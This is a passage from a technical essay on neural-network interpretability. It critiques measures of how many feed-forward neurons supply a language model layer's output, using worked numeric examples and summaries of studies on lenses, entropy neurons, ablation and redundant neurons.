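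The Gini index is less useful here. In its usual form it measures inequality, from 0 when all shares are equal to almost 1 when one neuron has everything:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer, including silent ones. If k neurons contribute equally and the rest are silent, G is 1 − k/n. In a Llama 2 layer with 11,008 neurons, it would be 0.9999 for one contributor, 0.999 for ten and 0.991 for a hundred. Adding silent neurons would also raise it, although they change nothing about the output. (Some fields use the name "Gini index" for 1 − Σᵢ sᵢ², which contains the same information as the effective number. Gao and colleagues don't specify which they mean.)

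### Lengths or squared lengths

Calculating the shares from squared lengths instead of lengths can change the result more than switching between the two counts. For example, if there is one write of length 1 and a hundred of length 0.1, the large write has 9% of the total length, and the effective number is about 60. With squared lengths, its share is 50%, and the effective number is about 4.

Squared lengths are the natural choice when the writes point in unrelated directions. If the hundred small writes are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length 1, no longer than the large write. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 10, and plain lengths are the better measure. A neuron's contribution to the output therefore depends on the direction of its write as well as its size.

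### Writes that cancel

The signed share takes direction into account:

cᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ · y) / ‖y‖²

The signed share measures how far a write moves the output y in its final direction. A write that points the other way has a negative share. Without a bias, the signed shares add up to one, because the writes add up to y. If the writes are at right angles to one another, the signed shares equal the shares of squared length.

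The leave-one-out distance instead measures the effect on the layer's prediction. It is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predictions with and without the neuron:

d( softmax(E y), softmax(E(y − mᵢvᵢ)) )

This concerns only the layer's own prediction, and leaves aside how later layers respond to the neuron's absence.

A layer with three writes shows how much these measures can disagree. The writes are (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (0, 1), where each pair gives the logits of two tokens. The two large writes cancel, so the layer's output is (0, 1).

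| Measure | Question it answers | Write (10, 0) | Write (−10, 0) | Write (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size share | What fraction of the total size of all writes does this one have? | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| Signed share | How much of the final output does this write supply, after cancellation? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out distance | How much would the layer's prediction change without this write? | 0.387 | 0.726 | 0.203 |

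The effective number of contributors, calculated from the size shares, is 2.2. It measures how many writes make up most of the total size, but here most of that size has no effect on the output because the two large writes cancel each other. By signed share, the smallest write supplies the whole output. Removing both large writes would change nothing, but removing only one would change the prediction more than removing the smallest write, because the other large write would no longer be canceled.

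Leave-one-out distances can also be small for important neurons. Suppose two neurons each write (10, 0, 0). Removing one leaves the probability of the first token above 99.9%, and the distance is only 0.007. Removing both reduces that probability to 33%. Small leave-one-out distances can therefore come from many weak contributors or from a few strong ones that duplicate each other.

Signed shares avoid that problem, since each duplicate gets a share of one half. However, they don't give a reliable count. For example, shares of 2 and −1 add up to one, but the formula for the effective number gives 0.2 contributors.

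### Size that does not affect the prediction

Size shares and signed shares also count any part of a write that raises every token's logit equally, such as most of neuron A's long write in the opening four-neuron example. Subtracting each write's average logit before calculating the shares corrects for this.

| | Size share | Size share, corrected | Signed share | Signed share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
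| Neuron A | 66% | 15% | 95% | −20% |
| Neuron B | 24% | 64% | −10% | 92% |
| Neuron C | 9% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Neuron D | 2% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

Without the correction, neuron A seems to supply nearly the whole output, and neuron B seems to work against it. With the correction, B supplies most of the output that affects the prediction, consistent with the earlier finding that removing B moves the most probability. The effective number of neurons rises only from 2.0 to 2.2, even though the largest contributor changes from A to B.

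For a real model, the correction means measuring each write's logits over the whole vocabulary instead of its length in the residual stream. The uncorrected shares are still useful for studying the layer's effect on the stream, since later layers take the stream as input, not the logits.

### Shares in real models

Geva and colleagues used 2,000 examples from Wikipedia text to measure how much of the total write size in each layer came from the ten largest writes. In both the WikiText model and a 24-layer GPT-2, the share was usually about 5%, but it exceeded 10% in some layers, including layers 8 to 16 of the WikiText model. Ten neurons are only 0.24% of a layer, so these shares are far more than equal, but most of the total still comes from the other neurons.

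These figures limit the effective number. If the ten largest writes make up exactly 5% of the total, the smallest of them is at most 0.5%, and so is every write outside the ten. The effective number is therefore between 200 and about 2,100. If the ten make up 10%, it is between 100 and about 830. Measured by write size, hundreds of neurons usually contribute.

Geva and colleagues nevertheless say that extreme writes dominate the output in the last two layers of the WikiText model. They found that fewer than 4% of the top tokens in those layers' outputs belonged to a recognisable concept, and they attribute this to the extreme writes.

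The two findings are compatible if the large writes point the same way and the small ones don't. Suppose ten aligned writes make up 10% of the total size, and 2,000 equal writes in unrelated directions make up the other 90%. The small writes mostly cancel, so their sum is about a fifth as long as the sum of the ten large ones. The ten large writes therefore have a combined signed share of about 96%. Geva and colleagues didn't measure signed shares, so this is only a possible explanation.

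They did find that large writes affect tokens' scores much more than typical ones. They looked at cases in which a layer moved a token into first place, where it stayed until the end. In GPT-2, the highest score that any of the ten largest writes gave the token averaged 8.5, compared with 0.2 for ten random writes. In the WikiText model, the figures were 1.2 and 0.02.

The largest writes also contain much of the information about how close the WikiText model is to its final prediction. Geva and colleagues sorted similar value vectors into groups and used the groups of the ten largest writes to decide when the model could skip its remaining layers. The early prediction matched the final one 94.1% of the time, compared with 92.9% for classifiers that used the layer's whole output.

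### Using write size to select neurons

Researchers also use write size to find neurons connected with a particular behaviour. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, a different team from the one behind the Composition Score, looked for neurons that predict when a model will give a false answer. They used a measure called CETT, which divides the length of a neuron's write by the length of the layer's output:

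‖mᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖y‖

They chose this ratio because activation alone ignores the length of the value vector. They describe it as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron, but it is not a true fraction because it can exceed 1. In the example with cancelling writes, the ratios are 10, 10 and 1. Their total, 21, shows how much the writes cancel. It would be 1 if they all pointed in the same direction.

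In Mistral-7B, a classifier using 0.035% of the neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by the average length of their writes. They combined the top 3% from cases in which a model used tools such as search engines incorrectly with the top 3% from correct cases. Classifiers that used 2 to 16 of these neurons could detect unnecessary tool calls. However, random sets of neurons worked almost as well. The difference was at most 0.011 in AUC, a measure of detection on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

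A neuron can therefore carry this information without making a large write, but the sign of its coefficient matters. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the AUC for detecting tool calls with wrong arguments was 0.891 when the classifier received signed values and 0.854 when it received only magnitudes.

Both studies count how many neurons are enough to detect a behaviour, not how many produce the layer's output. For example, two neurons may be enough to detect that a model is about to make a mistake, while thousands of others produce nearly all of the layer's output.

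### One neuron at the first token

At certain tokens, a single neuron can supply almost the whole output. Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few places in the residual stream at a few tokens, often only the first. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them in Qwen3-4B to the feed-forward part of one layer, where the first token's vector becomes hundreds of times larger.

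*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in a gated layer. Suppose one number in the layer's input, x, becomes very large. For neurons whose gates open in response, the gate value and input value both grow in proportion to x, so the coefficient grows in proportion to x². The other neurons switch off. The layer's output then approaches x² times a fixed sum of value vectors, in proportions that depend only on the model's weights.

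In the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron out of 8,192 has 99.98% of the squared size in this fixed sum. The entropy-based count, calculated from squared sizes, is 1.002. This describes the limit as x becomes very large, whereas the actual value of x at the first token is about 8.8. At that value, the neuron's value vector still has a cosine above 0.9 with the layer's real output, so at least 81% of the output's squared length lies along it. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

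In the five other models that Mao and colleagues examined, two or three neurons share this role. Their value vectors have very similar shapes, so the output still points in essentially one direction.

The other tokens in the same text don't have this pattern. In one sequence of five random tokens, x was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the others, and only the first had massive activations. Averaging over tokens could therefore hide the clearest cases where one neuron dominates.

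Massive activations are also a real example of large writes that cancel, although in different layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or a few late layers add values of about the same size as the massive activations and the opposite sign. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the model Gao and colleagues used for the Composition Score, massive activations appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st. Measuring one layer at a time would reveal a dominant write but not its removal by a later layer.

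This dominance seems to have more to do with attention than with predicting words. Later tokens often attend heavily to the first one. When Mao and colleagues set x at the first token of LLaMA-3.2-1B to −7.5 or less, the massive activations disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%.

### Counting experts instead of neurons

In a mixture-of-experts layer, one can count whole experts instead of neurons. An expert's write is its output, Eᵢ(x), multiplied by its routing weight, gᵢ. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measure its size as

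gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

The routing weight alone can mislead, because an expert that the router picks may still output almost nothing. Suppose two experts have routing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and outputs of length 1 and 3. Multiplying each weight by the output length gives contributions of 0.6 and 1.2, so the expert with the lower weight contributes two-thirds of the total. The effective number of experts is 1.8.

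Herbst and colleagues also ranked experts by how much each one raised the logit of a particular word. They used a language model to describe what each expert does, then wrote prompts in which the expert should promote a certain word. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to that word's logit or among the eight largest. Only ranking first suggests dominance, because the model they tested, OLMoE, uses eight experts for each token.

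*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about DeepSeekMoE, in which a router picks six of 64 experts for each token. It concludes that the expert with the highest routing weight closely approximates all six together. The cosine similarity between the two results was as high as 0.95 in some layers, and using only the top expert raised perplexity by about 5%.

The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems because both vectors include the residual stream. Chaudhari and colleagues compared the stream plus the top expert's output with the stream plus the output of all six experts. Sharing a large component makes two vectors similar even when their other components differ. For example, suppose two expert outputs are at right angles to each other and to the stream, and each is 23% as long as the stream. Adding the stream to both raises their cosine from 0 to 0.95.

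A fairer comparison would leave out the residual stream. If the outputs of six experts are equally long and at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 0.41 with their sum, so a dominant expert should be well above that. Another test could keep the stream and check whether adding the top expert gives a higher cosine than the stream alone.

The perplexity result doesn't have this problem, because it measures how well the model predicts without five of the six experts. It suggests that the top expert and the rest of the model are enough for most predictions. But the rest of the model includes two shared experts that process every token, which Chaudhari and colleagues largely set aside. Without a test that removes all six routed experts, it's unclear how much of this performance comes from the top one. The 5% increase may also be larger than it sounds, because their plot shows the logarithm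 of perplexity. If the 5% refers to the logarithm, a perplexity of 10 would rise to 11.2, which is a 12% increase.

When one expert dominates a layer, its output could still come from one of its neurons or from hundreds. Finding out which would require applying the same formulas to the individual writes inside the expert.

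## Whether a neuron's word prediction shows what the neuron does

The top-token test and the Composition Score both use the output matrix to interpret vectors from inside the model. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which Geva and colleagues call a naive assumption. If a layer uses different coordinates, the projection still gives every token a score, but the scores may have little to do with how the layer affects the output.

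Vocabulary projection also leaves out a neuron's effect on later layers. In a 32-layer model, the output of a neuron in layer 5 stays in the residual stream until the output matrix turns it into logits. The 27 later layers also read the stream, so the neuron's output can change what they add.

### Evidence from value vectors

Even in the upper layers of the WikiText model, at most 3.5% of value vectors predicted the word that came next in the text that activated their neuron most. But some often predicted the next word across their neuron's 50 most activating texts, including one that predicts "part" (correct in 92% of them) and one that predicts "line" (84%).

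The chance level of 0.0004% is too low because it treats common and rare tokens as equally likely. A fairer baseline would pair each value vector with the text that most strongly activates another neuron chosen at random.

The comparison with random vectors in the 2022 paper avoids this problem. Value vectors' top tokens belonged to a concept more than twice as often as those of random vectors, and the gap was wider for some kinds of concept. In the WikiText model, the only concepts Geva and colleagues found among the random vectors' tokens were names, with none based on meaning or grammar. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens shared a meaning, compared with 4% for random vectors. One GPT-2 value vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens.

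These concepts appeared in every layer, including the lower layers of the WikiText model, where top tokens almost never matched the next word. So a value vector can have readable top tokens without predicting the next word. It might instead mark the topic for later layers to use.

Some interventions also support the projection. Geva and colleagues increased the weights of ten value vectors in GPT-2, chosen for the tendencies they promote, and the toxicity of the model's text fell by almost half. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that projecting the stream with the model's own output matrix strongly predicts how well steering works, even though the layers' coordinates don't fully match.

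### The layer's output is harder to read

The evidence is worse for the layer's output, the reference point for the Composition Score. Its top tokens belonged to a concept even less often than those of random vectors, although counting stop words and punctuation as concepts raised the share to 46% in GPT-2 and 39.4% in the WikiText model. Geva and colleagues conclude that the projected output is not interpretable.

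The comparison with random vectors is rough because those vectors were drawn to resemble value vectors, not layer outputs. An output that is hard to interpret can still be a useful correction. For example, if the stream gives "the" and the comma too little probability, a layer can raise both, although they share no topic. The shortage of concepts therefore doesn't make the distances wrong, but it does make it less plausible that the layer's output is a self-contained prediction, which a single neuron might have supplied.

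### The tuned lens

Researchers call vocabulary projection of the residual stream the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that vectors in the middle of a model may be organised very differently from the final ones. The tuned lens tries to correct for this. As Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, it translates a layer's stream h before projecting it:

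p = softmax(E(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b. Training adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence between this prediction and the model's final one. (The formula leaves out the final rescaling of the stream.)

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on four models, including Llama 2 7B. In Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens in over 75% of the readings from layer 1, but in only 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as guesses based on word frequency, made before the model has gathered enough context.

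Some of these guesses may come from the lens instead of the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens because of the constant b, which is the same for every input. However, Gupta and colleagues studied a different model and report control experiments to support their interpretation.

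They also tested the lens without relying on its readings. They took the stream from a question about sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. This supports using the lens to read the whole stream at those depths.

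A single neuron's write is a different kind of vector. Adding b to every neuron's translated value vector makes all the neuron predictions more alike for a reason unrelated to the neurons. The translated writes also no longer add up to the translated output, because their sum includes b once for each neuron. Leaving out b solves both problems, but the lens was trained with b included.

### Direct and indirect effects

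A neuron's total effect is the change in the model's output when its coefficient changes. Its direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through some other component, and a study has to specify which component. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) separates the direct effect of a vector in the residual stream from its indirect effect through later layers.

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, which are also the logits of "tea", "coffee" and "juice". A neuron writes (1, 0, 0), which causes a later layer to add (−1, 2, 0). The neuron's word prediction is "tea", but its total effect is (0, 2, 0), which raises only the logit of "coffee".

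Lee and colleagues estimate the total effect with Jacobians, matrices that describe how a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. For a value vector v in layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the estimated change in the logits is

E (I + J_L) … (I + J_{ℓ+1}) v

Here I leaves a vector unchanged and J_k gives the response of layer k. Vocabulary projection is what remains if every J is zero.

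They tested this on autoencoder features, which, like neurons, have a coefficient and a fixed vector. They strengthened each feature after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The table gives the average share of those 25 tokens that also appeared in each method's top 25.

| Model | Vocabulary projection | Tuned lens | Jacobians |
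|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Jacobians did best in all four models, and their relative advantage was larger in earlier layers, where a write passes through more layers. They sometimes made an unreadable feature clear, as when the top tokens of one GPT-2 feature changed from unrelated fragments to "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". But even the best average was fewer than four tokens out of 25. The Jacobian estimate holds only for small changes around a particular input, so it can miss what happens when a feature becomes much stronger.

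The tuned lens was no better than plain projection. Lee and colleagues think this is because the lens was trained on whole residual streams, which differ in length and structure from a single feature's vector.

### What the Jacobian lens adds

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts. Their Jacobian lens has one matrix per layer, which gives the average effect of a small change in the stream on the final stream at the same position and all later ones:

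J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

Projecting J_ℓh instead of h then gives a list of words that h tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

The Jacobian lens can reveal intermediate steps. On a prompt with the answer "red", it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments below them, and the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the stream. On prompts that required several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others.

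As a way to predict the next token, however, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because they designed it to find words that the model could say later as well as the one it will say next. A Composition Score calculated with this lens would still add up correctly, since

E J_ℓ y = Σᵢ mᵢ E J_ℓ vᵢ

but it would compare the words that neurons make more likely over a stretch of text, not their predictions of the next word. It would also be unreliable in roughly the first third of the layers, where the lens's readings are mostly noise.

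Averaging can also hide what a vector does in a particular context. If a neuron promotes "Paris" in one text and suppresses it equally in another, its average effect on "Paris" is zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures how removing an autoencoder feature changes the output in different contexts. The changes rarely point in a single direction, and they vary most for features involved in operations such as copying, where the affected word depends on what the model has to copy. If neurons behave similarly, no fixed word prediction can describe a neuron's effect on every input.

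A token's score also can't distinguish the meanings of a word. "Bug" has one row in the output matrix, whether it means an insect or a software fault. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits such rows into simpler features. When the model preferred "bug" to "insect" after a sentence about a programmer and a crash, the features that contributed most were related to software defects. Two neurons can therefore both have "bug" as their top token but promote it through different features.

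### Vectors that work but can't be read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives examples of vectors with strong effects but unreadable projections. Nadaf averaged the stream over prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracted the average over prompts without examples. Adding the resulting vector to the stream could make a model do the task. For forming plurals, past tenses and Spanish translations, accuracy exceeded 90% in some models, yet the vectors' top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Across models, an average of only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers.

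This makes sense if the vector contains an instruction, as Nadaf concludes. A vector that makes a model form the plural of any noun need not promote "cats" in particular. These vectors come from the whole stream, but what a neuron writes to it could also contribute to an instruction.

Nadaf also reports that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer in the stream before steering. The clearest case is naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B. Steering was 88% accurate, but the expected token was among the logit lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time. That maximum came from the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered model was therefore unlikely to give the expected token, so this gap is weak evidence that the lens missed an answer.

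In a separate count, a tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. That lens only rescaled and shifted each number in the stream, so it couldn't correct for rotated coordinates. Small neural networks trained to find the answer succeeded in 5 of the 10 original cases, so in at least those cases the stream contained information about the answer that the output matrix could not extract.

### Entropy neurons

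A neuron can affect the output without favouring any word, even in the last layer, where no later layer can respond to it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is but have little effect on which token it ranks first. (Entropy here measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the tokens.)

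They looked for neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had long value vectors but affected every token nearly equally. They measured this as the variance, across tokens, of the cosine between the value vector and each token's row in the output matrix. Low variance means the neuron's prediction is nearly flat. Training penalises large weights, so such long vectors probably have some use.

The explanation involves the final normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the output matrix. In GPT-2 it subtracts the average of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, the standard deviation grows, so everything else in the stream shrinks and all the logits move closer together.

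Suppose a stream has four numbers. The first three are the logits of A, B and C, and the output matrix ignores the fourth. The normalisation rescales every stream to a length of 3.6, without subtracting the average. The stream (3, 2, 0, 0) already has that length. If a neuron writes (0, 0, 0, 6.2) to this stream, its length doubles, and rescaling halves the first three numbers.

| | Logits after normalisation | Prediction (A, B, C) |
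|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 3, 2, 0 | 71%, 26%, 4% |
| With the neuron | 1.5, 1, 0 | 55%, 33%, 12% |

The neuron's own prediction is completely flat, but it lowers the model's confidence in A by 16 percentage points and leaves the ranking unchanged.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's coefficient with its average and measured the change in the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The average size of this change is the total effect. To measure the direct effect, they made the same replacement but kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value.

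In the example, if the neuron's average coefficient is zero and A is the correct token, the replacement raises A's probability from 55% to 71%. The total effect is 0.25. With the divisor fixed, the logits remain (1.5, 1, 0), so the direct effect is zero.

Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but didn't differ significantly for the random ones. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of its total effect.

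They also found directions in which a neuron's writing has almost no effect on the output matrix's result. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions and measures how strongly the matrix passes on each one. Of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small, about a dozen had strengths close to zero, and the entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into these. The same pattern appeared in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, where neurons that wrote mainly into the weakest 1% of directions also acted largely through the normalisation.

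One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The neuron also responds to repetition. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, the model became much more confident the second time. Capping the neuron's activity at its average from the first passage lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting that confidence. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its level in the first passage.

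Entropy neurons are a serious problem for measures based on word predictions. An entropy neuron's nearly uniform prediction can be closer to the layer's prediction than the predictions of the neurons that supply the layer's words, as the uniform prediction was in the earlier two-neuron example. A low Composition Score could then come from an entropy neuron that supplied no words. The uncorrected size of its write would show that the neuron has an effect, but the size corrected for the average logit would be close to zero. Removing the neuron and projecting the layer's output would show almost no change, because this leaves out the final normalisation.

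Even a readable word prediction can mislead about what a neuron does. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's output closer to the ordinary token frequencies, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. Someone who looked only at the neuron's word prediction might expect the opposite effect.

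### Which layer prediction to use

Since the model adds a layer's output to the residual stream before making any prediction, there are two candidates for the layer prediction:

softmax(E y) and softmax(E(x + y))

The first describes what the layer adds, and the second describes the running prediction after that addition. Here x is the stream before the layer, without rescaling. The choice matters because, when a layer changed the stream's top token in the WikiText model, the new top token was rarely the layer's own top token.

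Suppose the stream's logits for A, B and C are (5, 4.5, 0), so its top prediction is A. The layer has two neurons with coefficients of 1 and value vectors (0, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 0). Its output is their sum, (−1, 0, 2), which alone gives C a probability of 84%. Adding this output to the stream gives (4, 4.5, 2), so the layer changes the top prediction from A to B, even though its own prediction is C.

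| | Value vector | Distance from the layer's own prediction | Change in the running prediction if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Neuron 2 | −1, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Both distance columns give Jensen-Shannon distances. Neuron 1's prediction is much closer to the layer's, but neuron 1 mainly promotes C, which is very unlikely in this context. Removing neuron 2 changes the running prediction almost twice as much as removing neuron 1 does, and makes A the top prediction again.

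To find out which neuron affects the running prediction, one should therefore include the stream, remove each neuron in turn, and measure how the prediction changes. Comparing each neuron's prediction with the running prediction would not work, because most of the running prediction may come from earlier layers. In the WikiText model, the stream's top token already matched the model's final choice about a third of the time in the lowest layers. A neuron could resemble the running prediction just because it favours the same token as the stream, even if it adds very little to the stream itself.

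Including the residual stream still doesn't account for how later layers respond. The running prediction is the model's own prediction only in the last layer, with the final normalisation applied.

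## What the scores can and cannot show about mechanism

Gao and colleagues describe the Composition Score as a way of assessing whether a model's output depends on a few neurons or on a broad network of them. Dependence is a causal claim, but the score only compares predictions. Getting from a score to a claim about mechanism takes four premises:

1. The neuron with the nearest prediction contributed to the layer's output.
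2. Removing that neuron would change the model's prediction.
3. A high score means that the prediction needed many neurons.
4. Neurons are the right parts to count.

Two of these fail because the formula allows a neuron to be nearest without contributing, and a layer to score high when one neuron produces the whole prediction. Whether removing a neuron changes the prediction varies from neuron to neuron and has to be tested. The choice of parts is partly a convention, but experiments can show that some choices work better than others.

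### Whether the nearest neuron contributed

The nearest neuron can be one that writes nothing, as the silent lookalike showed. It is easy to calculate how much the nearest neuron writes on any given input, but Gao and colleagues don't report this. Even a neuron that writes a lot may not have supplied the layer's words, because it could be an entropy neuron.

### Ways of removing a neuron

Researchers test whether a neuron matters by replacing its coefficient, recomputing the rest of the model, and measuring how much the final prediction changes. The replacement can be zero, the coefficient's average over many texts, or its value on a different text.

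Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these can be very different interventions. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron's coefficient is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint. Replacing a with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

For example, the coefficient might be 5 on the true statement, 3 on the false one, and 4.5 on average over a larger set of texts.

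| Replacement on the true statement | New coefficient | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Value on the false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Only the midpoint removes the neuron's signal about whether the statement is true. The average leaves half of it, and zero reverses it and makes it four times as strong.

In four models with seven to nine billion weights, Ahmad and colleagues gave one or two neurons their partner values. This reduced the models' preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%, so a single neuron can matter a great deal. However, this change is a dose of −1, which reverses the signal rather than removing it. If the response is roughly linear, removing the signal would reduce the preference by about half as much.

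### Neurons that duplicate one another

A neuron can also produce an effect that other neurons would produce if it were removed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were often among the most influential on the same texts. It estimated each neuron's influence from its gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes with the neuron's coefficient. It then tested the groups on new texts by setting their neurons' coefficients to zero.

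One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 texts ending in "an", zeroing these neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Zeroing six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

Shilov and colleagues also did the reverse. In those six layers, they kept only the group and four neurons that are influential on many kinds of text, and zeroed the other 86,006 neurons. The median divergence was just 0.053. They then removed members of the group from this stripped-down model, using 100 texts.

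| Members of the group still active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four, without the neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Three, without the neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the neuron in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the other five neurons are removed, yet removing only that neuron changes the result very little. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

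Other groups lack this reserve. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both results come from models with most of the neurons in the tested layers removed, so the effects in an intact model may differ.

Even if the nearest neuron is the source of a layer's prediction, removing it could leave the model's final prediction unchanged, because neurons in other layers promote the same words.

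### Later layers that offset a removal

Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 1.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, a name that suggests some components switch on only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition is there all along and that removal merely releases it. They measured how much later components, mostly single neurons, contributed to the true-or-false verdict at different doses. Within the normal range of doses, the contribution followed a straight line:

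E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the first neuron's signal, and γ is negative for components that oppose the signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it, 16 reinforced it and 13 showed no reliable response. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so opposition may be less common among other components.

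Whole layers also partly cancel each other in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream, counting its attention and feed-forward parts together. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer, on average, partly reversed what the previous one added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern.

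To test whether one layer causes the next layer's response, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the first layer's contribution before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it could make the next layer add something similar instead, mostly in early layers. They also found that the next layer cancels some directions in the contribution almost completely, while others grow by about half.

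So a layer can cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The Composition Score compares neurons with their layer's whole output, including any part that is later cancelled, so a neuron that dominates the output may have contributed mainly to that part.

If removing a neuron has little effect, the neuron may have contributed little, a duplicate may have made the same contribution, or later layers may have compensated for the removal. Holding later layers at their original values helps to separate these cases, because it prevents those layers from compensating.

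### Large writes with little effect

No later layers can compensate for a removal in a model's last layer, but even there a large write can have little effect. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) assigns individual roles to 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small.

One neuron, an "exception neuron", is highly active on 11.3% of tokens, typically where the preceding text leaves the next word unclear. It and four others form a core that promotes common words such as "the" and "and". Ten "differentiators" suppress wrong candidates for the next word, and five "specialists" respond to boundaries such as the start of a paragraph.

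| Group | Neurons | Share of output length when the exception neuron is highly active | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
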